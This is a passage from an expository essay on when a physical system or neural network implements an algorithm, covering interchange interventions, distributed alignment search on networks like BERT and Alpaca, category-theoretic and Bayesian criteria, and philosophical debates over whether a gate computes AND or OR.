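The minus signs in the last equation are essential. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs are mismatched, so the circuit's answer is 1. In the network, K₁ and K₂ are 0 while K₃ and K₄ are 1. The sum inside the last ReLU is −1.98, so Y is 0, which gives the right answer. If the two weights were +0.99, Y would be 1.98 and the answer would be wrong.

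Agreement on inputs is only part of the requirement. An experimenter can test the internal variables with an interchange intervention, which runs the model on one input (the base) but replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input (the source). Suppose the base is (1, 1, 1, 1), the source is (1, 0, 1, 1), and she swaps in the source's values for the first pair.

In the circuit, the base input sets B₁, B₂ and C to 1. On the source input, B₁ is 0 because the first two inputs differ. Putting that 0 into the base run leaves B₂ at 1, so B₁ and B₂ now differ and C becomes 0.

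In the network, the base input sets all four values in the first hidden layer to 0, so Y is 0 and the answer is 1. On the source input, H₁ is 1 and H₂ is 0. Putting these two values into the base run, with H₃ and H₄ still at 0, sets K₁ and K₃ to 1 and K₂ and K₄ to 0. Y is then 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which maps to 0. The answer changes from 1 to 0 in both models, although all four inputs in the base run are still equal.

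The table also covers every other swap, because each sum is 0 or 1 no matter which input its hidden values come from. The circuit is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network.

Some interventions would break the match. If someone forced both H₁ and H₂ to 1 during the base run, the rule for B₁ would give 1 because the two values are equal, and the circuit's answer would be 1. But Y would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network's answer would be 0. Geiger and colleagues let the maps be partial, so this is not a counterexample under the definition. No input makes H₁ and H₂ positive at once, and a constructive abstraction covers only values that arise in the model's own runs. The first version of the commuting condition was stricter, since it tested the evidence counter even at 13 mV. A claim of implementation whose maps cover fewer states is easier to satisfy but gives less information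 about how the system behaves when something unusual happens to it.

### Changing the variables before grouping them

Constructive abstraction requires the detailed model to already have suitable variables to group. A second circuit from Geiger and colleagues lacks them. It has the same four inputs, an internal variable D₁ that is 1 when the first two inputs are equal, and an internal variable D₂ that is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The output C copies D₂. No variable represents whether the last two inputs are equal, and overriding D₁ has no effect on the output.

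We can recover the missing information from D₁ and D₂, because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ equals D₂. Suppose we describe the second circuit with B₁ and B₂, where B₁ is D₁ and B₂ is 1 if D₁ equals D₂. Under this description, the second circuit becomes the first. The change is reversible because B₁ and B₂ determine D₁ and D₂, and Geiger and colleagues call such a reversible change of variables a translation.

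A translation loses no information, so it is always an exact transformation. But an intervention that is simple under the new description can be complicated under the old one. Setting B₁ to 1 in the second circuit requires fixing D₁ at 1 and giving D₂ a new rule that makes it 1 when the last two inputs are equal. If B₂ is already fixed, D₂ has to be a constant instead.

These operations go beyond hard interventions because they rewrite functions as well as fixing values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) worked out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction*. They allow any operation that turns one causal model into another, but single out sets of operations that obey the same algebraic laws as hard interventions. For example, two operations aimed at different variables must give the same result in either order. Any translation produces a set that meets this requirement, so an experimenter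 can still change one variable of the new description without disturbing the others.

Geiger and colleagues define implementation by combining translation and grouping. A system L implements a procedure H if H is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of L, a relation they call abstraction under translation. The translation determines the variables, and the grouping then discards detail that is irrelevant to the procedure.

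The definition is relative to a class of permitted translations. For example, the second circuit implements the first if every reversible change of variables is allowed, but not if none is. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm when translations are unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues respond by distinguishing true claims of implementation from explanatory ones. Most research on neural networks allows only linear translations, such as rotations.

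### Searching for a map

Trained networks are not designed to match a particular algorithm, so researchers have to search for the map. Early searches tried different groups of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-neuron network to show how searching by groups of neurons can miss a match.

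The network computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its two hidden values are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) gives a sum that large, 1.88. The candidate algorithm copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into V₂, and outputs "true" if both are 1.

Suppose we match V₁ with h₁ and test the match with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1). In the algorithm, the swap sets V₁ to 1, so the output becomes "true". In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the output is still "false". The outputs differ because each neuron mixes both inputs. The two equations rotate the input by 20 degrees, and rotating the hidden values back separates the inputs again. If we swap the first of the rotated-back values and then restore the original rotation,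 the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true", matching the algorithm.

In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds one by trial and correction. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions that each of the algorithm's variables will occupy after rotation. The search then repeats four steps:

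1. It picks a base input and one or more source inputs, and works out the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. This output is the target.
2. It runs the network on the same inputs, rotates the hidden values, replaces the chosen dimensions of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back.
3. It lets the rest of the network run and compares the output with the target.
4. It adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error.

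With one source input and a rotation R, the new hidden values in step 2 are

R⁻¹(P₀(R h_base) + P₁(R h_source))

where P₁ keeps the dimensions assigned to the variable, and P₀ keeps all the others. Only R changes during the search. The network and the algorithm stay as they were. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version, in which any learnable reversible function can replace the rotation. The report's name for such a function is an alignment map.

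The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The same-or-different circuit has 16 possible inputs, so a swap with one source has 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of base and source. Larger tasks have too many combinations to test them all, so researchers test a sample. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models, and perfect alignment requires the diagram to commute under interventions.

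A useless map can still score well above zero, so results have to be compared with the score such a map would get. Suppose someone tests B₁ on the 256 combinations but swaps a part of the network that affects nothing. The network keeps its original answer every time. The algorithm's answer changes only when B₁ differs between base and source, which happens in half of the combinations. The two agree in the other half, so the score is 50 per cent.

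### The network that compared two pairs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied the search to a network trained on the circuit's task, which psychologists call hierarchical equality. They represented each object as a random vector instead of a single digit, and trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples until it answered all of them correctly. The network also made no errors on objects that were not in its training data.

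They then tested three algorithms that solve the task. The first determines whether each pair matches and compares the two results, as the circuit does. The second has a variable only for whether the first pair matches and leaves everything else to the final step. The third stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the final step. For each algorithm, the search learned a rotation from 640,000 example swaps.

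| Variables in the algorithm | Best score, layer 1 | Best score, layer 2 | Best score, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 55% | 52% |

The rotation made a large difference. A search through groups of individual neurons in the first layer reached only 60 per cent for the first algorithm, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one reached 73 per cent. The researchers then searched the part of the layer that represented "the first pair matches" for a smaller part that represented the first object, but the scores stayed at about 50 per cent. They concluded that the network had computed the relation itself and was not just storing the objects for later comparison.

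This was good evidence that a network trained only on examples can implement a simple symbolic algorithm, at least relative to rotations. The second algorithm also scored 99 per cent, but the two are compatible, since the second is the first with one variable left out. The reported scores are the best of three attempts and come from the swaps used to learn the rotation, so they are better evidence that a suitable rotation exists than of how well it would work on new swaps. The researchers also ran the search on a network with random weights that performed at chance. The search achieved nothing when the network was small, but the score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

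A second experiment in the same paper shows that a perfect score can be misleading about what a network has computed. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with a variable for whether one word entails the other scored 100 per cent in the ninth layer. But the part of the layer that represented this relation could be split almost perfectly into a part for each word. The swaps worked because they moved both words together, which moved the relation too. The map, rather than the network, combined the two words into a relation at that layer, much as a map could do the counting for the leaky circuit.

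### The language model that judged prices

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a much larger network, the 7-billion-parameter language model Alpaca, which they had not trained for the task. They gave it a lower and an upper price and told it to answer "yes" only if a third amount lay between them. The amounts ranged from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars, and the two bounds were between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, because the model made too many errors outside that range. Alpaca answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly.

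Their search also learned how many dimensions each variable needed. They tried it on four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so comparing answers could not distinguish them. The first checks whether the amount is above the lower bound, then checks the upper bound in the final step. The second has a separate variable for each bound. The third calculates the midpoint between the bounds and compares the amount's distance from it with half the width of the range. The fourth passes both bounds to the final step as a single range.

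| Variables in the algorithm | Best score | Approximate score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| Above the lower bound; below the upper bound | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint of the range | 70% | 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | 60% |

To see what these scores measure, suppose the base question asks whether 7 dollars lies between 2 and 6, and the source question asks whether 5 dollars lies between 3 and 8. In the second algorithm, the base amount passes the lower check and fails the upper one, so the answer is "no". The source amount passes both. Replacing the result of the base's upper check with the source's result changes the answer to "yes", although 7 is still greater than 6. The swap counts as a success if the corresponding change inside Alpaca also makes it answer "yes".

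The two algorithms with boundary checks did much better than the others, both absolutely and relative to a random rotation. Each check took up only 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions at the relevant place in the network. Wu and colleagues found that the model had computed the checks by about its tenth layer, shortly after processing the amount, and later copied the results to the position where it produced its answer.

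A powerful search can find patterns that hold only for the examples it learned from, so the researchers also tested the maps in new situations. A map for the lower-bound check, learned on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, scored 94 per cent on that range and 95 per cent on the range from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The map for both checks scored 83 per cent when irrelevant text came before the question, and 83 per cent again when the model had to answer "True" or "False". These tests were important because the search also reached up to 69 per cent on a version of the network with random weights, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. The maps it found in that network scored zero in the new situations.

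The experiment supports the claim that Alpaca approximately implemented the boundary checks across several versions of the task. The results don't satisfy the formula for exact transformation, which requires agreement after every intervention. Perfect agreement was hardly possible, because the algorithms always give the right answer and Alpaca was wrong 15 per cent of the time. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca answered incorrectly, the map for both checks still scored 71 per cent, so the researchers suggest that the model was using the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right output.

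The lower scores are weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search does not prove a structure is absent, because the network might encode a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate. A search is also limited to algorithms that somebody has thought of.

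## The criterion in category theory

The commuting condition applies to single steps, but a decision usually takes many. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine, extends the condition to whole sequences of inputs. Some researchers also use its language to define physical computation.

### From single inputs to sequences

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow that ends at an object combines with any arrow that starts there, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it combines with unchanged. When three or more arrows follow one another, it doesn't matter which pair we combine first.

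The input sequences of the evidence counter form a category with one object. The arrows are the finite sequences of positive and negative signals, such as "+ + −". We compose two arrows by writing one sequence after the other. The empty sequence is the identity arrow, and the object is only a place for the arrows to start and end.

A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves identity arrows and combinations. The counter's procedure is a functor, D, from the category of input sequences to the category of sets, whose arrows are functions. D sends the single object to the set of five counts, and it sends each sequence w to a function D_w, which turns a starting count into the count after w. For instance, the function for "+ +" turns −1 into 1. The circuit is another functor, T, from the same category. It sends the object to the set of covered voltages and each sequence to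 its effect on them. (Since g pairs each pulse with one signal, we can use the same sequences for both.)

A natural transformation connects two functors that start from the same category. It supplies one function for each object, so here it is a single function f from voltages to counts. It must satisfy

f(T_w(s)) = D_w(f(s))

for every sequence w and every covered state s. An implementation map is therefore a natural transformation from the system to the procedure.

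Nobody could check this equation for infinitely many sequences, but it follows from the equation for single inputs. The proof is by induction on the length of the sequence. The empty sequence changes nothing, so both sides equal f(s). Now suppose the equation holds for a sequence w, and add one more input, x. Writing wx for w followed by x, we get

f(T_wx(s)) = f(T_x(T_w(s))) = D_x(f(T_w(s))) = D_x(D_w(f(s))) = D_wx(f(s)).

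The first and last steps hold because T and D are functors. The second step is the single-input equation for the state T_w(s), and the third is the assumption about w. So the equation holds for wx too, and therefore for sequences of every length.

The second step requires f to be defined at the state T_w(s). In the sound circuit it always is, because pulses change only the voltages that the latch has not frozen, and those voltages stay in the range from −25 mV to 25 mV.

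The proof also requires exact equality. Suppose each positive pulse adds 10.5 mV instead of 10, and positive and negative pulses alternate. After nine pairs the voltage has drifted to 4.5 mV, which still rounds to 0. The next positive pulse raises it to 15 mV, so the green lamp comes on although the procedure's count is 1. Horsman and colleagues accept diagrams that commute within a tolerance, but point out that anyone who chains many such steps must track how the errors spread.

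Causal models can be treated similarly. In 2022 Jun Otsuka and Hayato Saigo described a causal model as a functor and the abstraction of one model from another as a natural transformation, so that interventions on the two models correspond. In 2021 Eigil Rischel and Sebastian Weichwald built a category of causal models in which the error of a two-stage simplification is bounded by the errors of its stages.

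### What the equation leaves open

Every system implements any procedure that has only one state, because the map f sends every physical state to that state and both sides of the equation are always equal. This is fairly harmless, since such a procedure never distinguishes anything.

A constant map can also satisfy the equation for a more interesting procedure, such as the evidence counter. Once the counter reaches +2, it stays there whatever signal arrives. If f assigns +2 to every state of a rock, the square commutes for every sequence of signals, and the rock counts as an implementation.

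The usual remedy is to require f to be surjective, meaning it must reach every state of the procedure. Chalmers's definition includes this requirement. The rock's map reaches only one of five counts, so it isn't surjective. Surjectivity doesn't exclude the one-state procedure, because a constant map reaches its only state. Requiring the outputs to match does exclude it for most systems of interest, because a one-state procedure always gives the same output and those systems don't.

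Neither requirement excludes the input memory that troubled Chalmers. An input memory is also a functor, and its states are all the possible records. For any procedure with the same inputs and any starting state q, exactly one natural transformation sends the empty record to q. This is the map Chalmers described, which sends each record w to D_w(q). It is surjective whenever the procedure can reach all its states from q. Moving to category theory therefore gives no new protection against triviality arguments. The input memory is a general consequence of the definitions (a case of the Yoneda lemma), so a defender of the criterion still has to add something like separate components or limits on information.

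### Bisimulation

A stricter criterion would require a one-to-one match between physical states and states of the procedure. The sound circuit would fail it, because 10 mV and 13 mV both correspond to a count of 1. In 2001 the philosopher and computer scientist Matthias Scheutz argued that definitions based on one-to-one matches are untenable and that implementation should be defined using bisimulation instead. He thought this would exclude unwanted implementations and fit the way people use computers.

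A bisimulation is a relation that pairs states of one system with states of another. A state can belong to several pairs. Paired states must have the same output, and whenever an input can take one member of a pair to a new state, the same input must be able to take the other member to a state paired with that new one. If both systems are deterministic and f satisfies the commuting condition with matching outputs, pairing each state s with f(s) gives a bisimulation.

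Bisimulation also allows for redundancy in the procedure. Suppose a programmer writes the evidence counter with two "accept" states and makes it alternate between them after the decision. The circuit stays at 20 mV. A function from circuit states to procedure states can map 20 mV to only one of the two "accept" states, but a bisimulation can pair it with both. This seems right, because no user could tell the two states apart.

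Bisimulation can be too coarse a criterion. Two deterministic systems have bisimilar starting states exactly when they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. If we compare only final outputs, Chalmers's two devices that always output zero are bisimilar, although only one of them tests for primes. Scheutz accepted that implementation in his sense does not determine how complex a system's causal structure is, and he left the consequences for functionalism open. To distinguish the two devices, we would have to treat some of their internal values as outputs, and we would again have to decide which internal values matter.

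### Abstraction/representation theory

Horsman and colleagues add a user to the diagram. A physicist begins with an object, represents it abstractly and calculates what it will do, whereas the user of a computer begins with an abstract problem and uses a physical system to find the answer. To add the binary numbers 01 and 10, she encodes them as high and low voltages in two registers, lets the circuit run and decodes the final voltages as 11. Nobody needs to work through the addition, so she relies on the diagram to commute for inputs that nobody has checked.

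This is why they require a well-tested theory of the device before it counts as a computer. They also require a way to encode and decode, at least one physical operation that turns inputs into outputs, and diagrams that commute. When the physical and abstract answers differ too much, an engineer redesigns the device and an experimenter revises the theory. They say the device is not yet computing in either case.

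The encoding must not depend on the result. Horsman and colleagues criticize a common way of arguing that a stone or a soap bubble computes, in which somebody lets the system run, examines its initial and final states, and then chooses a computation and an encoding that connect them. Nobody has used the system to predict anything, because its final state was needed to choose the computation. The requirement also excludes Putnam's rock, whose map depends on the states it actually passed through.

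Fixing the map in advance does not limit how much of the computation the map can do. Before the first pulse arrives, we can write down the map that recovers the leaky circuit's pulses and counts them, and its predictions will be correct. The emphasis on confidence also has the odd consequence that a better theory could turn an experiment into a computation without any change in the device. Horsman and colleagues say that researchers who use slime moulds and other unusual devices are often experimenting rather than computing, because their theories are too weak to predict how larger versions would behave.

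Their most distinctive requirement is a computational entity, which is whatever encodes the problem and decodes the result. A student or a program that uses a calculator is one. A cat that walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program for solving a differential equation is not computing the solution, because it can't encode such a problem. When teams of people did long calculations by hand, the computational entity was whoever set the problem and read the answer, not the people calculating, if they saw only their own small steps.

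Horsman and colleagues insist that the presence of such an entity is an objective fact that two observers could investigate and settle, so whether a system computes would not depend on anyone's opinion. It is less clear how the requirement applies to a brain, which has no separate user. They count anything that can encode and decode, and note that communication theorists already treat circuits and photodetectors this way. But if a photodetector qualifies, a retina presumably does too, and the requirement may exclude very little. If only something more sophisticated qualifies, we need an account of encoding that does not already assume that the brain computes.

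### Computation as a pair of functors

Dehghani and Caterina (2023), in *Physical Computing*, object that this theory does not restrict the representation and so resembles Putnam's simple mapping account. Their replacement uses two categories. In one, the objects are physical systems and the arrows are physical processes. In the other, the objects are usually types of data, such as whole numbers, and the arrows are programs. A physical computation is a pair of functors between them, one that represents physical processes abstractly and one that realizes abstract processes physically.

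Category theory adds a precise account of how computations combine. Because a functor preserves combinations, two commuting squares placed side by side always make a larger commuting square, as in the proof above. Natural transformations instead relate two representations of the same physical processes. Dehghani and Caterina's example is an adding machine whose states we can read as decimal, octal or binary numbers.

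Their strict definition requires the two functors to be inverses, so that going from a physical process to its abstract counterpart and back recovers the original. Hardly any device meets this requirement. In the evidence counter, for example, a count of 1 does not determine the voltage. Dehghani and Caterina therefore also offer a looser version, in which the functors form an adjoint pair. Abstract processes from the representation of a physical system *p* to an abstract object *a* must then correspond one-to-one to physical processes from *p* to the realization of *a*. In their view, this allows different physical systems to realize the same computation.

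They also argue that functors build in the causal and counterfactual conditions that other researchers had added to the simple mapping account and that the theory of Horsman and colleagues lacks. The claim about functors is partly right, because a functor must assign something to every process in the physical category, including those that never happen, provided that whoever defines the category puts them there. But a functor alone can be trivial, sending every physical system to one object and every process to the identity arrow. This trivial functor always exists, even for a system incapable of computation, which they suggest would have no functor. Excluding it depends on the second functor, so the definition becomes less restrictive, or at least harder to assess, once the functors no longer have to be inverses.

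### Systems that select their own next operation

Dehghani's later paper, *Autonomous Physical Computation* (July 2026), makes the criterion stricter in two ways. One concerns noise. The physical regions that stand for different abstract states must be separated by more than twice the uncertainty in the physical state. A system that starts in or just outside a region must also be very likely to land inside the correct next region.

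The sound version of the evidence counter does not meet this requirement. Its regions touch at 5 mV and 15 mV, and leaving gaps between them would not be enough, because adding 10 mV preserves any error in the voltage. A voltage just outside one region would end up just outside the next. The circuit would need a mechanism that pulls each voltage back towards a multiple of 10 mV.

The other change is the closure criterion, which concerns autonomy. Let F_o be the effect of a physical operation o on the system. A system is closed when some part of its own state, y, selects the next operation through a rule C:

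next state = F_C(y)(current state).

Dehghani developed the criterion for a droplet that bounces on a vibrating bath. Each bounce makes a wave that fades slowly, so the bath stores a record of the droplet's recent path. The slope of the waves pushes the droplet, so this record affects where it goes next. Perrard, Fort and Couder shifted the timing of the bounces by half a cycle relative to the waves. The droplet then retraced its path for a while, and its new waves cancelled the old ones, erasing the record.

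The droplet writes, stores, reads and erases information, but Dehghani concludes that it is not an autonomous computer. The experimenters did not identify separate regions with a table of transitions between them, and they chose when to shift the timing. To close the loop, he proposes a detector that triggers the shift when the wave energy exceeds a threshold and stops it when the energy falls below a lower one.

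Closure doesn't measure how much a system computes. Dehghani points out that a controller that alternates between two operations forever is closed and satisfies the commuting condition, although it does nothing interesting. He also accepts that a system can implement an abstract procedure even if someone else selects its operations. The criterion therefore distinguishes two kinds of implementation and is not a further test for implementation itself.

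To apply the criterion to a decision procedure, we must choose what to treat as inputs and what to treat as operations, and the formula does not settle this. In the evidence counter, the latch determines whether a pulse will change the voltage, so this operation depends on the circuit's own state. The pulses come from outside. If we treat them as inputs, the circuit seems closed, but if we treat "add 10 mV" and "subtract 10 mV" as operations, something outside the circuit is selecting them.

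### Maps from physical states to beliefs

Many decision procedures involve beliefs about something the system can't observe. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) examines when we can consistently describe a machine's physical states as such beliefs. The description uses a map ψ that assigns each state a probability distribution over the possible hidden facts, and a model of how those facts produce the machine's inputs. If an input takes the machine from state y to state y′, using Bayes' rule to update ψ(y) on that input must give ψ(y′).

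This is the same commuting condition, with probability distributions as the abstract states and Bayes' rule as the update rule. The map need not reach every distribution, so surjectivity has to mean that it reaches those the procedure would reach.

One of their examples is a machine that stores only k, the number of positive signals minus the number of negative ones. Suppose the hidden fact is whether a shipment is good. A good shipment gives a positive signal 75 per cent of the time, and a bad one 25 per cent of the time. If both are equally likely at the start, each positive signal triples the odds that the shipment is good and each negative signal divides them by three. The map must therefore assign the state k a probability of 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ) that the shipment is good. This is 50 per cent when k is 0, 75 per cent when it is 1 and 90 per cent when it is 2.

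Another machine keeps separate counts of positive and negative inputs. Subtracting one count from the other gives a commuting map to the first machine, so the first machine's interpretation can also be applied to the second. Under this interpretation, a machine that has counted five positive and three negative inputs also has a belief of 90 per cent. But we can equally interpret the two counts as beliefs about the bias of a coin, where every bias from 0 to 1 is possible. Virgo and colleagues emphasize that we cannot tell from the machine's dynamics which interpretation is correct.

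They also show that the condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose a finite machine is so noisy that any input can take it from any state to any state. Whichever state results must represent the belief that the input justifies, so all the states must represent the same belief. Even a tiny chance of such jumps therefore rules out every interpretation except those in which the machine never learns anything.

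The condition allows a machine to do anything when it receives an input that its supposed beliefs rule out completely, because Bayes' rule is undefined for such inputs. An interpretation that attributes certainty to a machine therefore leaves part of its behaviour untested. The beliefs don't have to be true either, because the condition doesn't refer to the machine's actual surroundings.

A machine that only updates beliefs makes no decisions. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent can't see the state of the world directly, receives signals about it, and tries to earn as much reward as possible over time. A machine counts as solving one if its states map to beliefs that update correctly and its output in each state is the best action for the corresponding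 belief. With ω(m) for the machine's output in state m and π* for the rule that gives the best action for a belief, the second condition is

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

The evidence counter shows why actions matter. Once the count reaches +2, a negative signal leaves it unchanged, but Bayes' rule would lower the belief from 90 to 75 per cent, so the counter fails the earlier test. Biehl and Virgo, however, let the model depend on the machine's action, so we can suppose that signals carry no information after the machine has accepted or rejected. The belief should then stay at 90 per cent, just as the count stays at +2.

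We still need rewards that make the counter's outputs optimal. Suppose each step in the correct decision earns 1, each step in the wrong one loses 1, waiting earns nothing, and every step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent. At a count of 2, accepting earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per step on average, or 8 in total after discounting. The other values are calculated the same way, assuming the machine acts optimally after waiting.

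| Count | Belief that the shipment is good | Value of accepting for good | Value of waiting for another signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 75% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.0 | 7.6 |

The counter waits at 0 and 1 and accepts at 2, which is the better choice in each case. The negative counts mirror these, with rejection in place of acceptance. The counter therefore solves this problem exactly, although nothing in it represents a probability or a reward. It may also fit other problems.

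Biehl and Virgo's example comes from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1. Under ψ, this number represents the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. If the number is 0.1 and the first of two possible signals arrives, Bayes' rule and the machine's update both give about 0.23, so the action changes. The example proves that such machines exist, but it is little evidence of how common they are, because Biehl and Virgo built this one from Sondik's solution.

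The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as an agent when doing so improves our predictions of its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo instead test whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with the beliefs and goals we attribute to it. They require perfect updating and optimal choices, so a brain that only approximates Bayes' rule falls outside their definition. Later work in the same research programme, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets only a system's outward behaviour. That approach needs no map from physical states, but it can't distinguish a system that updates a belief from a lookup table that gives the same responses.

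## Views on which preserving transitions is not enough

Suppose an electronic gate takes two voltages and produces a third. Each voltage is either low (1–4 V) or high (5–9 V), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) point out that an engineer can use this gate for two logical functions. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

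| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The map that reads the gate as AND and the map that reads it as OR both satisfy the commuting condition for every input. Interventions don't distinguish them either, because forcing a voltage high has one physical effect, and each map translates that effect correctly. The same is true of any procedure. If a map f commutes with an update rule D, and r is a reversible renaming of the procedure's states and inputs, then the map "apply f, then r" commutes with the rule "undo r, apply D, then apply r". In the gate, D is AND and r swaps 0 and 1, so the new rule is OR, because NOT (NOT a AND NOT b) equals a OR b.

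More tests of the same kind therefore can't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR. But a factory's managers would care whether their machine accepts only parts that pass both safety checks or any part that passes at least one. Some philosophers conclude that something besides the transitions must determine which function the gate computes, while others reply that there is no fact about which one it computes.

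### What the states represent

Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, connects a gate to a robot arm that senses pressure on the left and right of its grasping surface. (His gate gives a high output when at least one input is high. This example swaps high and low, so the output is high only when both inputs are high.) In one arm, a high input stands for pressure on that side and a high output stands for pressure on both sides, so AND explains when the arm moves. In another arm, a low input stands for pressure. The output is low whenever something presses on at least one side, so OR explains the movement. Because the two arms contain the same gate, Shagrir argues that something outside the gate must determine which function it computes. He holds that the function depends on what the voltages represent.

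In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) requires a computing system to implement some formalism, such as an automaton. The system must also have physical magnitudes that represent things in another domain, such as its surroundings, and it must mirror that domain, that is, preserve certain relations that hold there. In the first arm, for example, the output voltage depends on the input voltages in the same way as "pressure on both sides" depends on the pressure on each side.

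These conditions exclude stomachs, hurricanes and rocks, which represent nothing, although Shagrir allows that any physical system could compute something under certain circumstances. According to Fresco and colleagues, he applies the representation condition to computation, not implementation. On this reading, the gate implements both AND and OR in each arm but computes only one of them. Shagrir could therefore accept the commuting condition as an account of implementation and still deny that it determines what a brain computes.

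One objection is that if computing required representing, it would be circular to explain how a brain represents things partly by what it computes, as many philosophers hope to do. Shagrir sees very little evidence that computation helps explain representation, and he thinks his view is compatible with a naturalistic account of the mind in any case.

Rescorla disputes the claim that implementation requires representation. He objects that an ordinary elevator can follow its controller's table, although most philosophers would deny that its states represent anything. Shagrir could agree that the elevator implements the table and deny only that it computes. That answer is consistent, but it implies that a device engineers routinely describe with a computational model does not compute, unless Shagrir can find something that the elevator's states represent.

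### Robust mappings and physical organisation

Gualtiero Piccinini defends a mechanistic account, on which a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process states defined without reference to any particular material. In a 2020 book that Fresco and colleagues quote, he calls swapping the labels "a purely observer-dependent maneuver", because it doesn't change how the gate works or what it can do. If both members of a committee must approve a proposal, then either member can reject it. These are two descriptions of one rule, and a mechanist can say the same about AND and OR in the gate.

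Piccinini holds that the real difficulty is deciding which physical states belong together. Fresco and colleagues discuss a circuit, originally Shagrir's, that raises this difficulty. It operates with three voltage ranges: 1–2 V, 3–4 V and 5–6 V. The output is in the lowest range when both inputs are, in the highest when both inputs are, and in the middle range otherwise. The output then moves a robot arm by a small, medium or large angle.

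The circuit computes AND if we count 1–4 V as 0 and 5–6 V as 1, and OR if we count 1–2 V as 0 and 3–6 V as 1. If we treat 1–2 V, 3–4 V and 5–6 V as three separate values, it computes a three-valued function. Higher voltages stand for 1 in both two-valued descriptions, so the two differ by more than a swap of labels.

Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account from 2024 suggests a way to choose, because it requires a physical state to reveal exactly as much about the computation as its abstract state does. Under the AND grouping, an output of 1–2 V shows that both inputs were 0, whereas an output of 0 from AND leaves open that one of them was 1. The physical state reveals too much, so the grouping seems to fail. The OR grouping fails in the same way, because an output of 5–6 V shows that both inputs were 1, so only the three-valued function meets the requirement.

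This approach is attractive because it relies only on physical organisation, so applying it doesn't require knowing what the voltages represent or what the circuit is for. The condition also excludes the input memory that troubled Chalmers, in which the records reveal the entire history of inputs. It doesn't determine whether the simpler gate computes AND or OR, because each voltage range reveals exactly as much as its label under both maps. But Shagrir lists Anderson and Piccinini among those who leave the assignment of values such as 0 and 1 out of computational theory, so they need not regard this as a gap.

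Fresco and colleagues doubt that the finest description is always the right one. In 2015 Piccinini had defended something close to that view on different grounds, arguing that computing systems usually perform their "maximal task", which uses all the inputs and outputs they can distinguish. Fresco and colleagues reply that a computer's arithmetic unit often doesn't perform its maximal task, because designers give it more inputs than any single operation needs. Evolution doesn't guarantee an efficient design either.

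Shagrir instead argues that a theory that does not distinguish AND from OR can't explain why one of them explains the first robot arm and the other explains the second. A mechanist can reply by including the wiring to the sensors in the explanation, as Piccinini did in 2015 when he let a computation's identity depend on a system's immediate inputs and outputs. Pressure causes a high voltage in the first arm and a low voltage in the second. This is a good answer for the two arms, but it doesn't help with the circuit that has three ranges, because the voltages and the movements of its arm are the same under all three descriptions.

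### The function a system serves in its surroundings

Fresco and colleagues propose looking beyond the system to what it does for the organism or machine that contains it. They use "function" to mean an effect that a part is supposed to have and that helps explain why the part exists. Pumping blood is a function of the heart, but making a thumping noise is not.

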